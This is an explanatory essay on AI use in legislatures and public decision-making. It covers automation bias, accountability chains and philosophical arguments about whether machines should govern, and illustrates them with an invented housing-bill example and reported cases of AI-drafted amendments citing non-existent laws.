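# Human-centred AI design and democratic judgement in legislatures and public decision-making

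## What are democratic judgement, human-centred design and automation bias?

Legislatures and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise documents, advise officials, draft texts and sort cases. Democratic theory is relevant to this use because it concerns who may decide public questions and to whom those people answer. Human-centred design is also relevant, as an engineering practice that builds systems around the people who use them or live with their effects. Officials who leave more and more of the reading, weighing and wording to a machine may end up signing decisions they have not really made. Psychologists who studied pilots in the 1990s used the term "automation bias" for one cause of this problem.

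### A summary and an amendment

In an invented example, a committee is due to vote on a housing bill in the morning. The evening before, a committee member's assistant pastes the forty-page bill into a language model, a program trained on very large collections of text to generate text. He asks for a one-page summary and an amendment giving tenants a right of appeal against eviction. Both arrive within a minute and read well. But the summary leaves out clause 14, which would let landlords see tenants' payment records. Landlords and tenants' groups have fought over this clause for months. The draft amendment relies on a "Tenancy Appeals Act" that does not exist. The assistant skims the two pages and forwards them to the member, who reads them on her way to the committee. She raises no question about clause 14, votes for the bill and tables the amendment in her own name.

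A member of a legislature is an elected representative. The assistant is on the staff, employed by the member or the institution, and voters can remove only the member. Democratic judgement means deciding a contested public question by weighing reasons and interests, where the people who decide must justify the decision publicly and can lose office over it. Whether a Tenancy Appeals Act exists does not call for democratic judgement, because a librarian can settle it. Whether landlords should see payment records does, because people with different interests will go on disagreeing after they have all the facts. The summary is harder to classify, because picking out the main points of a bill looks like clerical work, but leaving out clause 14 treats the dispute over it as unimportant, which is itself contested.

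The language model served here as a decision support system, which is software that gives a person a score, recommendation, summary or draft and formally leaves the decision to that person. A program that gives a judge a risk score before a bail hearing is another example. The office also had a human in the loop, meaning that a person had to review or approve the output before it took effect. Two people had this role, and they missed both errors. In *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on the European Union's AI Act, Calvano, Curci and colleagues (2025) distinguish this arrangement from a human *on* the loop, who supervises a system and intervenes when necessary. A clerk who watches software sort constituents' letters and moves any that it misfiles is on the loop. A person can fill either role without checking the output carefully.

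Accountability has a fairly exact meaning in public administration. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens included possible consequences because without them the actor would only be handing over information.

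He also described political accountability as a chain. Voters delegate power to representatives; in parliamentary systems, representatives delegate most of it to ministers, and ministers delegate to civil servants. In the other direction, civil servants answer to a minister, who answers for them to parliament, which answers to the voters, so unelected officials also have a part in democratic judgement. The member of the housing committee therefore has two roles, as a forum for the minister and as an actor before her voters. If she does not know about clause 14, she can neither question the minister about it nor tell her voters why she let it through.

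### Where human-centred design comes from

Human-centred design grew out of usability engineering, which aimed to make computer systems that ordinary people could operate. Cockton (2008), in *Revisiting Usability's Three Key Principles*, traced much of its foundation to a 1985 article by Gould and Lewis that drew on work at IBM. They told designers to study users and their tasks early, measure how people performed with a system, and revise the design after each test. Cockton was sceptical of the account that accompanied these principles, arguing that Gould and Lewis formulated them after the fact and that they were used partly in disputes within companies over who controlled the user interface. The principles still spread, and in 1999 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued a standard for human-centred design, ISO 13407. Maguire (2001), in *Methods to support human-centred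 design*, matched its stages with practical methods. Its successor is ISO 9241-210, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2025.

For public institutions, human-centred design means building a system around the needs, tasks and limits of the people who use it or are affected by it, and testing it with them. ISO's own definition is narrower and focuses on making systems "more usable", but two of its notes include more people. The standard has "human" in its name instead of "user" because it also covers effects on stakeholders whom designers would not normally consider users. ISO also counts anyone who uses a system's output as a user. The member is therefore a user of the language model even though she never opened it, and the tenants and landlords are stakeholders. A developer who tested the tool only with parliamentary assistants would have left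 all of them out.

Much then depends on what the designers think the tool is for. ISO defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. The language model did rather well if the goal was to produce a readable page by Thursday morning, and the assistant was probably satisfied, but the same page failed if the goal was to enable the member to defend her vote. Maguire's account of the 1999 standard includes the principle that designers should decide which parts of a job people ought to handle and which parts software can take over, based on human abilities and limits and the demands of the task. The member's accountability also matters, because she has to answer for the result regardless of who or what was better at producing it.

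### Automation bias and its neighbours

Airlines and aviation authorities automated cockpits largely to reduce human error, but by the early 1990s some researchers suspected that the new aids would also cause errors. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) examined cockpit checklists that keep track of skipped items and warned that they might solve some problems and create others. Kathleen Mosier then worked with Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, on a NASA research programme studying what they came to call automation bias. *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) applied the term to the errors people make when they use automated cues as a mental shortcut instead of attentively seeking and weighing information themselves. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output while discounting contrary information or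 failing to look for it.

Automation bias takes two forms. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, Skitka called them commission errors and omission errors. People make a commission error when they follow an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. The member made one when she tabled an amendment to the housing bill that relied on the Tenancy Appeals Act, which does not exist. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it, as happened with clause 14 of the bill. The two errors call for different kinds of vigilance. The Act's name on the page prompts readers to look it up, which would reveal the mistake, but nothing on the summary page prompts them to look for clause 14.

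Skitka's team defined the two errors strictly in a simulated flight task. Participants had an automated aid that was sometimes wrong and gauges that were always accurate, as they had been told. They made a commission error if they followed the aid's recommendation when the gauges contradicted it. They made an omission error if a gauge went into the red, the aid gave no prompt, and they did not react at all. A wrong reaction did not count as an omission error because it showed that the participant had noticed something.

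People also miss things without automation, so the team put a second group through the same events with no aid to separate the effect of automation from ordinary inattention. Similarly, the member might have missed clause 14 anyway with forty pages, one evening and no summary, and then it would be unfair to blame the language model for her silence. Commission errors don't allow this comparison, because people without an aid cannot follow its advice.

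Skitka considered two explanations for why people follow a machine against the evidence. They may stop looking once the advice arrives, or they may see the contrary evidence and give it less weight than the advice. The difference matters to designers because links from each sentence of a summary to the matching clause of the bill might help an assistant who has not checked the bill, but would help much less if the assistant has checked it and still believes the machine.

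Skitka stressed that automated aids are usually accurate, and that errors come from relying on them indiscriminately or inappropriately, as with other mental shortcuts. It is hard to know when to stop relying on an aid, and a language model's past performance can be a poor guide. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities of leading AI systems as "jagged", meaning that they may excel at difficult tasks and fail at some that look simpler. A legislative assistant who has seen a model summarise ten bills well may therefore overestimate how well it handles references to statutes.

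Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), used "misuse" to mean over-reliance on automation, which they said can lead to either poor monitoring or biased decisions. A related term, complacency, means monitoring an automated process less closely while other tasks compete for attention. Researchers long treated complacency separately from automation bias, until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) combined the two in one model of attention. Experiments need a stricter definition of over-reliance, as accepting advice that is wrong. It is measured by the share of wrong advice that a person accepts, and under-reliance by the share of correct advice that a person rejects.

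A well-known cause of under-reliance is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, typically after seeing it make a mistake that the same person would have forgiven in a human adviser. If the member learns on Friday that her amendment cites an Act that does not exist, she may ban the tool from her office and lose its good summaries as well as its bad ones.

Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it matches one's prior beliefs or stereotypes, so it can involve both tendencies. A member who already favours the housing bill may accept a reassuring summary without checking it, while a colleague who opposes the bill sends the same summary back for checking. An average over both offices would look like a healthy mixture of trust and doubt. An override is a person's decision to depart from what the system recommended. For the same reason, the frequency of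 overrides alone is weak evidence of independent judgement, since they may result from careful reading, aversion or prejudice.

### Three ways of losing judgement

Automation bias explains only part of what can go wrong when a machine's output informs a public decision. The most obvious problem is that people accept output without checking it. They may do so because of automation bias, but also because they lack time or because their manager expects them to pass on whatever the software produces. In each case, someone could have checked the output against the statute book or the bill.

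Checking is less useful when the options have been narrowed before a person sees them. The assistant asked the model for a right of appeal and received one. A longer notice period, free legal advice for tenants or a duty on landlords to offer mediation might have served the same tenants better, but none of these was on the page, so the member would not have seen them even if the page had no errors. Staff and lobbyists have always narrowed what members see, and a legislature could not function otherwise. Still, a member can ask her assistant what he left out and why, but he will not know if he adopted the model's selection without reading the bill. If many offices rely on the same model, they may also all miss the same alternative, whereas assistants with different politics would at least have left out different ones.

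Judgement is also lost when nobody can say who decided. Suppose a journalist asks why clause 14 went unchallenged. The member relied on her assistant, the assistant relied on a language model, and the company that built the model never saw the bill. Bovens, writing about organisations of people, called this "the problem of many hands". So many people work on a policy that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. A language model adds a contributor that cannot be an actor in his sense, because it holds no office and faces no consequences.

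Institutions can show where AI was used through disclosures and algorithm registers. A disclosure is a statement, attached to a document or decision, of whether and how AI was used in making it. An algorithm register is a public list of a government's automated systems, with the purpose, data and responsible office for each. Neither is likely to reveal shadow AI, the use of tools that the institution has not approved. If the assistant used a private account on his own phone, the register would have no entry for it, and the member might not know that there was anything to disclose.

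A legislature can also decide by rule who takes the blame. Bovens described hierarchical accountability, in which the person at the top answers to the outside world for everything that happens below, so the member answers for clause 14 whether or not she knew of it. The journalist then has somebody to question, but if neither the member nor her assistant ever weighed the clause, she has no reasons to give for letting it through.

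## Why should elected people decide if a machine might decide better?

It is easy to say that the housing committee member should have read the bill herself when the summary she relied on was bad, but harder if the machine does the job better than she does. The Albanian government has announced that an AI avatar will choose the suppliers for all its public contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025). The government hopes to remove corruption and bias by taking the choice away from officials. If the avatar picked better suppliers at lower prices, those officials would need a good argument for making the choice themselves again.

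### The case for handing decisions over

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups defences of democracy by whether they appeal to its results or to something valuable in the procedure itself, such as fairness. Instrumentalists consider only results. In *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy*, Arneson (2003) argued that democratic government is legitimate, when it is, because over time it produces better consequences for people than any feasible alternative. He meant this as a defence of democracy, but it works only as long as no feasible alternative would produce better consequences.

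In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", an autonomous system that has read everything in digital form and governs by its own judgements about justice and the common good. It knows what citizens want but does not have to do it. Instrumentalists can object that AI is biased, that hackers could take it over or that an advanced system might manipulate people. Lechterman replies that if engineers ever solve these problems, a consistent instrumentalist must regard handing over power as a moral obligation. A legislature that kept control of housing policy, knowing that the machine's policy would leave fewer families homeless, would be letting more families go homeless to keep its right to decide.

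More modest systems have similar attractions. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher gives the example of understaffed tax offices, where algorithms can find signs of evasion across sets of financial records that no official would think to connect. He also discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation may protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, and that privileged majorities may prefer human discretion because it favours them. Danaher does not endorse this argument, since programmers can build their own biases into code, but he thinks careful designers could reduce the problem.

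Some critics of parliaments would replace them with single-issue legislatures, each responsible for one area of policy. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, argues that if their case succeeded, it would also support decision-making by advanced AI. People who complain about ignorant politicians may therefore have argued for AI decision-making without intending to.

The argument for government by those who know best, which Viehoff calls "epistocracy" in *Authority and Expertise*, is much older than AI. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, sets it out in steps: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, those who know the answers should rule, and so the elite should rule. If a machine takes the place of the elite, a democrat can still deny that political questions have true answers, but will then struggle to call any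 law unjust. That leaves two kinds of reply. The democrat can argue from incapacity that the machine doesn't know the answers, though a better machine could refute this. The other reply is an argument from authority, that knowing the answers doesn't give a person or machine the right to rule.

### Knowing best and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund gives the best-known argument about authority. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better what to do. But he denies that knowing better gives them the right to give orders, and calls that inference the "expert/boss fallacy". Patients defer to doctors, but a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis.

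Estlund argues that expertise cannot justify rule, because people disagree about who has it. If those who know the truth should rule, then believers in the true religion, whichever it is, should rule everyone who mistakenly doubts them. He instead requires a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. A view can be mistaken and still qualify, but the view that one's own race should rule the others does not.

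Estlund thinks democracy must have some tendency to reach good decisions as well as being fair, because a coin toss is also fair and much cheaper than an election. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, but would hardly do so if jurors decided at random. A jury has this authority because evidence, cross-examination and discussion make its verdicts reasonably reliable. Estlund adds that the jury system would lose its value if jurors made little effort. By the same reasoning, a committee member who votes on a page she has only skimmed weakens the process that gives her vote its authority.

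The economist Bryan Caplan was unconvinced by Estlund's argument. In his reply, *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he wrote that "because I know best", if true, is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that defending democracy by what is generally acceptable comes close to arguing in a circle. Jason Brennan, a philosopher who favours epistocracy, concedes on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians that expertise does not entitle anyone to rule. He argues instead that incompetence can disqualify people from ruling others. But even if every member of the housing committee were incompetent, it would not follow that a machine should replace them, because voters could elect other people.

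Machines might challenge Estlund's argument more than human experts do, because it depends on reasonable doubt about who knows best, and a system could build up a record that leaves little room for doubt. This could happen where everyone agrees on what counts as success, as with forecasts of how many tenants will fall behind on rent. It is much less likely for clause 14 of the housing bill, because landlords and tenants would have to agree on what a good outcome is before they could agree that the machine reliably identifies it.

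### An equal say

Thomas Christiano bases democratic authority on equality. He explains in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011) that people disagree about justice as well as about their interests, so a society must treat its members as equals in a way that all of them can see. He calls this "public equality". Democracy achieves it by giving each person an equal say, and is therefore valuable in itself. A machine that decided housing policy would take away that equal say, even if its policy were better.

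Christiano thinks this value is conditional. A legislature loses its authority over a matter when it knowingly violates core democratic or liberal rights, for example by barring one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. A court may then strike the law down, if courts reliably catch such violations and leave other laws alone. It would still have been better for the legislature to decide properly. By the same reasoning, an equally reliable machine might have a role in checking bills for violations of basic rights. This reasoning would not give it a role in the rest of housing policy, which depends on principles that citizens dispute.

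Other philosophers doubt that equality is enough to justify democracy. *Equality, Bias, and the Right to an Equal Say* argues that a two-stage system giving some people more votes than others could also satisfy Christiano's principle. Lechterman raises a problem specific to machines. Monarchs and ruling experts stand above their fellow citizens, but an algocrat would not be a member of society. It would expect no privileges, and every human would be equally subject to it, so it is not obvious whom it would demean.

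This objection works better for an imaginary ruler than for the systems that governments can buy. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) discusses COMPAS, a commercial program that informs decisions about pre-trial detention in the United States. In the past, people could influence such decisions across many jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. Now the head of the company that owns COMPAS can do so by telling engineers which definition of fairness to use. A parliament that handed housing policy to a language model would likewise give power to whoever trains, instructs and updates the model, and those people do live among their fellow citizens. The equality argument would stop applying only if nobody controlled the system, in which case nobody could correct it either.

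### Decisions that citizens cannot follow

Danaher worries that people may no longer understand how they are governed. He uses "algocracy" for any system in which algorithms structure and limit how people deal with information and with one another, even if humans still supervise it. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by making both harder. He distinguishes this problem from the covert collection of personal data, since a government could get everyone's consent to use their data and still make decisions that nobody understands.

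Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm stores each item wherever there is free shelf space. Workers know that this saves space and time, but they can no longer find anything without the algorithm. Danaher fears that governments will gradually get into the same position, beginning with systems that are easy to follow. Even if citizens know that a system generally gets good results, he thinks they also need to be able to examine and challenge the factors behind those results, though not every technical detail.

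*The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, argues that opacity matters only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of duties owed to the public, and that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. Even if that is right about machines, it does little to excuse opacity in a legislature, whose members keep their duties to the public whatever software they use.

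Lazar asks what those in power decide, how they decide it and whether they are the right people to decide. A good outcome settles only the first question. The other two require "publicity", meaning that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether the right people decided in the right way. In one example, a town uses a computer to pick a hundred litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. The next day none of them can prove that they hold the office, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give them any authority. Those in power therefore owe explanations to the whole political community, as well as to the person a decision affects.

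Lazar disputes the common reply that accuracy matters more, which points out that most patients would choose the more effective treatment even if nobody understood how it worked. He answers that doctors can test treatments in trials and that their interests usually match their patients'. Political decisions often lack both safeguards. When a judge detains a defendant because a program predicts another arrest, nobody can observe what that defendant would have done if released. Lazar adds that citizens have reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator.

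Human decision-makers also invent reasons after the fact, but Lazar points out that institutions can explain their procedures, evidence and authority without knowing what any individual was thinking. He distinguishes a justification, which shows that a decision was acceptable, from an explanation of how it came about. Language models make this distinction more important because they can write persuasive reasons for almost any policy. A member who asks the model why it recommended dropping clause 14 will get an answer, but that answer may not describe what actually caused the recommendation.

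### Which arguments survive better machines?

Official guidance often mixes claims about what AI cannot do with claims about who should have the authority to decide. *Risks and challenges for parliaments*, published by the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of 183 national parliaments, advises them to use AI to support human decision-making and not to replace it. One reason it gives is that politically sensitive work needs a level of judgement and ethical consideration that "current AI systems cannot replicate". This is an argument from incapacity, because the word "current" limits it to what AI cannot do today.

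This argument is weaker than it was. The strongest models of late 2026 have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Lechterman thought that a chatbot might draft bills and answer constituents, but could not negotiate compromises or manage staff without human supervision. Models that carry out long tasks as agents have made that limit much less certain. But people can check whether a proof or a program is correct, and no such test exists for whether landlords should see payment records. The new abilities therefore do not show that the IPU is wrong about political judgement, but a parliament would be unwise to let its case for human control depend on the IPU being right.

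The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends democracy by arguing that many diverse minds reason better together than a few. Her argument also rests partly on performance, so a machine that outperformed a diverse assembly would weaken it. Estlund's argument is less vulnerable to this objection because it requires democracy to be only modestly good at finding answers, but it loses some force wherever machines have a track record that everyone accepts. Christiano's argument for equal say and Lazar's question of who may decide do not depend on how well the machine performs.

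Voters could try to answer Lazar's question by electing a machine. A chatbot called Alisa unsuccessfully challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018. An elected machine would have some claim to authority if voters could understand what it did and remove it. But Lechterman describes a further objection, that people would feel alienated from a world they had no part in making, even if it served their interests. He is unsure how strong this objection is, since many people might accept this in return for much less injustice.

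None of these arguments shows that elected people must decide whatever the consequences. Lazar accepts that a good enough end could in theory justify unauthorised power, but only if no less objectionable means would achieve something comparable. Usually there is a less objectionable means, which is to let the machine advise and leave the decision to people whom voters can remove.

### What citizens accept

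Citizens disagree about machine government too. Lechterman cites a 2021 poll by researchers at IE University in Spain, in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was above 75% in China, but 40% in the United States and 31% in Britain. In a European survey two years earlier, 25% favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. The wording probably explains part of the gap between the two European results, because answers about replacing politicians also reflect what people think of politicians.

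In an online experiment in April 2019, researchers randomly assigned 572 volunteers from a German survey panel, which was not representative of the population, to read one of three accounts of how the European Union (EU) might set its annual budget. In the first, EU politicians decided; in the second, an AI system decided alone; in the third, the AI proposed a budget and politicians passed it. All three accounts included the same spending chart, and respondents rated the process and its results on five-point scales.

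Respondents felt that citizens had little influence even when politicians decided, rating it 1.90 on average. That rating was 0.26 points lower when politicians passed the AI's proposal and 0.49 lower when the AI decided alone. Ratings of whether the process was fair and appropriate were 0.35 points lower when the AI decided alone than when politicians decided, but did not differ significantly when politicians passed the AI's proposal.

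The researchers had expected respondents to rate AI higher on results. Instead, respondents rated the AI alone at 3.15 for its chances of achieving the EU's goals, compared with 3.37 for politicians and 3.29 for the mixed arrangement. The difference between the AI and the politicians was statistically significant. So these respondents doubted the machine's competence as well as its democratic credentials. Their answers cannot show whether they would still object to a machine they believed to be better. They also answered before chatbots based on large language models became widely familiar. A stronger test would be to tell people that the machine gets better results and then ask who should decide.

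### When advice becomes rule

The mixed arrangement is the most relevant in practice, because governments already use AI to support policy decisions, as Lünich, Roth and Starke note in *With AI through the energy crisis?*. It looks like a good compromise between better results and democratic authority, but it works only if politicians can really reject the AI's recommendations.

Danaher doubts that human review will preserve this ability. Reviewers may be unable to understand the system, and if they need specialists to interpret it, power may move to the specialists. Legislators already depend on experts, but a committee that doubts one economist can call another and compare their accounts. Danaher sees dependence on experts as a compromise to improve on where possible, and he fears that systems relying on large amounts of data will widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

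Giving each citizen or member a personal AI assistant may not keep them in control of decisions. Danaher gives the example of chess in the mid-2010s, when teams of humans and computers played the best games. Top-ranked players could be a disadvantage on these teams because they second-guessed the computer too often. To play better, the humans had to defer more to the computer, which reduced their control.

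Legislators face the same pressure. If a system's advice has turned out well ninety-five times in a hundred, only a member who rejects it will have to explain herself. Each improvement makes the advice harder to refuse, though it gives the system no right to rule. Even if members still cast the final vote, advice becomes rule in practice when they can no longer assess it, have no alternative, or would face serious consequences for departing from it.

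The institution also needs to be able to stop using an AI system that advises it. The IPU recommends that a named person or body in each parliament have the authority to withdraw an AI system that does not meet the parliament's standards. It also describes a "human-in-command" model, in which oversight covers a system's wider social, legal and ethical effects as well as its individual outputs. The power to withdraw a system is of little use if staff can no longer do the work without it.

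The form of the advice also matters. A model could give the housing committee estimates of clause 14's probable effects on evictions and rent arrears, along with how uncertain those estimates are. The member would still have to decide how much tenants' privacy is worth against landlords' losses. If the model gives her only a recommendation to vote for the clause, that recommendation already contains a judgement about the trade-off, and she may not notice it.

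## What do legislatures use AI for, and what has gone wrong?

Parliaments have adopted AI faster than they have made rules for it. According to a preliminary figure in the IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), 88% of parliaments report using AI. The figure comes from the survey behind the IPU's *World e-Parliament Report 2026*, published in November, which covers 118 chambers in 89 countries. Two supranational parliaments also supplied data, according to the IPU's *Artificial intelligence* page.

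The 88% figure is hard to interpret because parliaments reported on themselves, and a chamber where one clerk transcribes debates with AI counts as much as one where most members draft with it. Some parliaments that answered no may also have members who use chatbots on their own phones.

The IPU advises parliaments to sort out governance first, then data, then technology. *Governance, Data, Technology* (Rey, 2026) reports that Unathi Thosago, the chief information officer of South Africa's parliament, disagreed with this order at the Brussels conference where the IPU launched the report. Thosago wanted parliaments to work on all three at once so that they would not fall behind in any. Rey agrees, because AI can help to digitise old records and label bills consistently. A parliament that waited for good data before using AI would have to produce that data without this help.

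Rey's more serious criticism concerns responsibility. The IPU wants each parliament to have a policy on permitted uses, a person who reviews what AI produces, and records of how people use it. It describes members as champions and users of technology, but assigns responsibility for AI mostly to staff and concedes that accountability "remains largely unaddressed". A clerk can answer to a manager for a bad summary, but in the chain that Bovens described, only the member answers to voters. The IPU does not discuss whether members should answer for how their parliament uses AI.

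### From transcripts to floor strategy

Some uses of AI come much closer to democratic judgement than others. A rough test is whether somebody could check the output without taking sides in a political dispute. Transcripts pass easily, because a clerk can compare them with the recording. Translations mostly pass too, and they can do a lot of good: India's parliament uses AI to make its proceedings accessible in 22 languages, as the IPU's *Innovation Tracker Issue 26* describes. In American states, lawmakers and lobbyists make transcripts of hearings posted on YouTube to keep track of hundreds of bills, according to Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*

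Search is also fairly safe if the system draws on the right records. The POPVOX Foundation, an American non-profit that works with legislatures, uses the term "institutional AI" for systems that are built for a particular parliament and answer questions from its own documents. For example, such a system can look up which committee has a bill and what has happened to the bill so far. Rey writes that the parliament of Mauritius already has a version of this. Users can easily check the documents a search returns, but they have no simple way to notice a document it missed.

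Summaries have the same weakness, and they also involve a choice about what matters. Current and former congressional staff told the Washington Examiner that they use language models to summarise reports, put dense text into plain language and do basic research. They have good reason to, since very long bills often reach members only hours before a vote. Without a machine's summary, many offices could realistically only skim the text or would not read it at all.

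Some of these summaries get very little attention from the people who send them on. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that an amendment summary Representative Anna Paulina Luna submitted to the House Rules Committee in June 2026 included the phrase "Claude responded". Luna said that "most staff" use AI. Nobody in the office had read the summary closely enough to delete the phrase, though the summary may still have been accurate.

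Members of the European Parliament table thousands of amendments, and Alessandro Chiocchetti, the Parliament's secretary-general, considers sorting them a suitable job for staff using AI. But sorting requires judgement, because somebody has to decide which differences between amendments matter. Suppose one amendment to a housing bill lets tenants appeal against eviction and another lets them ask the landlord for a review. Software that grouped them as near-duplicates would hide what the two sides were arguing about.

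Members and their staff also use AI to draft speeches, parliamentary questions, amendments and whole bills. The law professor Cary Coglianese told Transformer that a language model can help lawmakers get from a blank page to a first draft, and compared this help to a spell checker's. But a language model's draft, unlike a spell checker's corrections, includes policy choices. A tenant's right of appeal, for example, must specify who may appeal, how soon, and whether the tenant can stay in the flat meanwhile. A member who has not thought about these points may mistake the model's choices for standard legal wording.

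At least one office in the US House of Representatives has built an AI tool that gives political advice. Citizen Portal, which publishes machine-written summaries of public meetings, reports that a committee chair described the tool, built by Representative Keith Self's staff. It summarises newly introduced bills, sets out points of parliamentary procedure, recommends strategy for the House floor and can draft a regulatory impact statement. The office estimates that running the analysis costs less than a dollar. The recommended strategy can't be verified against records or statutes, because whether it is right depends on what Self wants to achieve and what he owes his voters.

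### Shadow AI and the official alternative

Senior officials from 23 parliaments met in Rome in May 2026 to compare their experience with AI. According to the IPU's summary, much of the AI use in parliaments is informal and undeclared. The officials described this shadow AI, such as the use of personal chatbot accounts, as widespread and growing. Some members buy AI tools with their parliamentary allowances, outside the parliament's negotiated contracts and data-handling rules. These accounts don't measure how common shadow AI is, and a parliament is unlikely to find out by asking people about use they have chosen not to declare.

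The officials thought that bans rarely work, because staff who have no approved tool that does the job will use whatever they can find. Widespread shadow AI can therefore be a sign that the official tools are poor. One parliament responded by building a library of approved connections that let people's unofficial tools reach tested infrastructure.

The European Parliament is building its own AI platform, the EPGenAI Hub, to meet the demand. The Next Web's *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (2026) reported in July that about 2,100 people, roughly a fifth of the staff, used AI every day. Officials were then testing the Hub and hoped to begin introducing it in September. Users would choose a model based on how sensitive their task was. Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Mistral Small would run inside the Parliament's own systems, while more powerful services such as ChatGPT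 and Claude would run outside them.

The Hub mainly addresses confidentiality. An assistant who pastes an unpublished draft into a public chatbot gives it to a company with which the Parliament may have no agreement. An internal model avoids this. Approved tools can still cause leaks, however. The officials in Rome worried that an office assistant program with access to unpublished committee papers might include material from them in a text meant for publication, unintentionally breaking parliamentary rules.

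Official tools also make a parliament dependent on its suppliers. One parliament told the Rome meeting that a provider had switched off its model two weeks earlier, so staff had to find, test and validate a replacement at short notice. The European Parliament's press service has said that the models on the Hub are under review, partly because European alternatives are becoming available.

An approved model can still invent a statute. If the assistant in the housing example had used the Hub, the Parliament would have known where the bill's text had gone, but the summary could still have omitted clause 14. Official approval may make users less careful if they assume someone has already checked the tool for accuracy.

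### Laws that do not exist

In July 2026, several committee chairs in the European Parliament complained that MEPs and their assistants were relying on AI to draft amendments. The Next Web lists three signs: a surge in amendments that needed translation, recognisable drafting styles, and occasional references to laws that do not exist. The surge is weak evidence, since MEPs may table more amendments for many reasons. Style is also weak evidence, because people who already suspect AI use can see signs of it in bad writing by a person. The references to non-existent laws are stronger evidence, because a person who misremembers a law is more likely to get the date or number of a real one wrong than to invent one.

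Chiocchetti gave a more detailed example at an event in the Parliament on 4 November. An AI tool, Chiocchetti said, had given an MEP mistaken legal advice that took the Parliament's lawyers two days to refute (Stanciuc, 2026, *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*).

The two days matter more than the mistake, which a human adviser could also have made. A chatbot can produce a legal opinion in a minute, but to refute it, a lawyer may have to go through every provision and judgment that might support it and explain why none of them does. Checking whether a cited act exists is quicker, so the invented laws that attract attention may take less time to correct. If many of the Parliament's 720 members regularly brought in advice of this kind, its lawyers would soon run out of time.

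The story is also partly reassuring, because the lawyers refuted the advice. Chiocchetti used it to argue that drafting and reviewing laws must remain the work of MEPs, so he had reason to pick a striking case. A single example cannot show how often MEPs receive bad advice from AI, or how often they act on it without asking a lawyer.

Roberta Metsola, the Parliament's president, made a different objection at the same event. Griera (2026), in *Metsola tells MEPs not to rely on AI when drafting laws*, quotes her as saying that drafting an amendment with AI "cannot replace fundamentally the constructive debate with a colleague". Her objection would hold even if the amendment contained no errors. MEPs who have to persuade a colleague from another party learn what that party will accept and why, and may change the amendment as a result. If they skip that conversation because a model has given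 them a polished text, they may not discover the objections until the vote.

Barry Andrews, an Irish MEP, thinks some of his colleagues clearly use AI for their questions, speeches and amendments. He understands why, given the workload, but regards these tasks as "core democratic functions which voters elected us to perform". His argument is stronger if it is about who takes part in the work, and not simply about members writing their own words, because MEPs have always had assistants who write for them. An assistant who drafts an amendment can tell the MEP which choices were hard and whom they might upset. If the assistant has only passed on a model's draft, neither of them may know these things.

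The administration plans new guidelines based on openness about the use of AI, keeping sensitive files out of public tools, and checking all work before it goes out. At present staff must label work done with AI, but MEPs need not. *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes a resolution that the Parliament adopted on 12 November by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. The resolution opposes purely automated political decisions and any use of AI that replaces human political responsibility. It would not have stopped the amendments that worried the committee chairs, because an MEP had formally taken responsibility for each one.

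### Bills that take longer to fix than to write

Congressional staff and outside groups now use Claude and ChatGPT to draft legislation. In the US House, the Office of Legislative Counsel, whose attorneys turn members' ideas into statutory language, has to correct these drafts. It reportedly spends more time doing so than it would need to write the bills from scratch. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarises reporting by Owen Dahlkamp of Politico, who spoke to eight current and former officials who have worked with the office. The officials described small errors with serious consequences.

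The claim about time comes from one person, whom Politico did not name, who had advised the office on the technology. Nobody seems to have timed the attorneys at both tasks. The claim is still plausible, because an attorney who starts from a member's idea knows why each phrase is there. With an AI draft, the attorney first has to work out what the member wanted, then whether each provision does it, and then which provisions the member never asked for. Four staffers who work on drafting told Politico that AI is an increasingly normal part of work in the House, which one House staffer called "absolutely terrifying".

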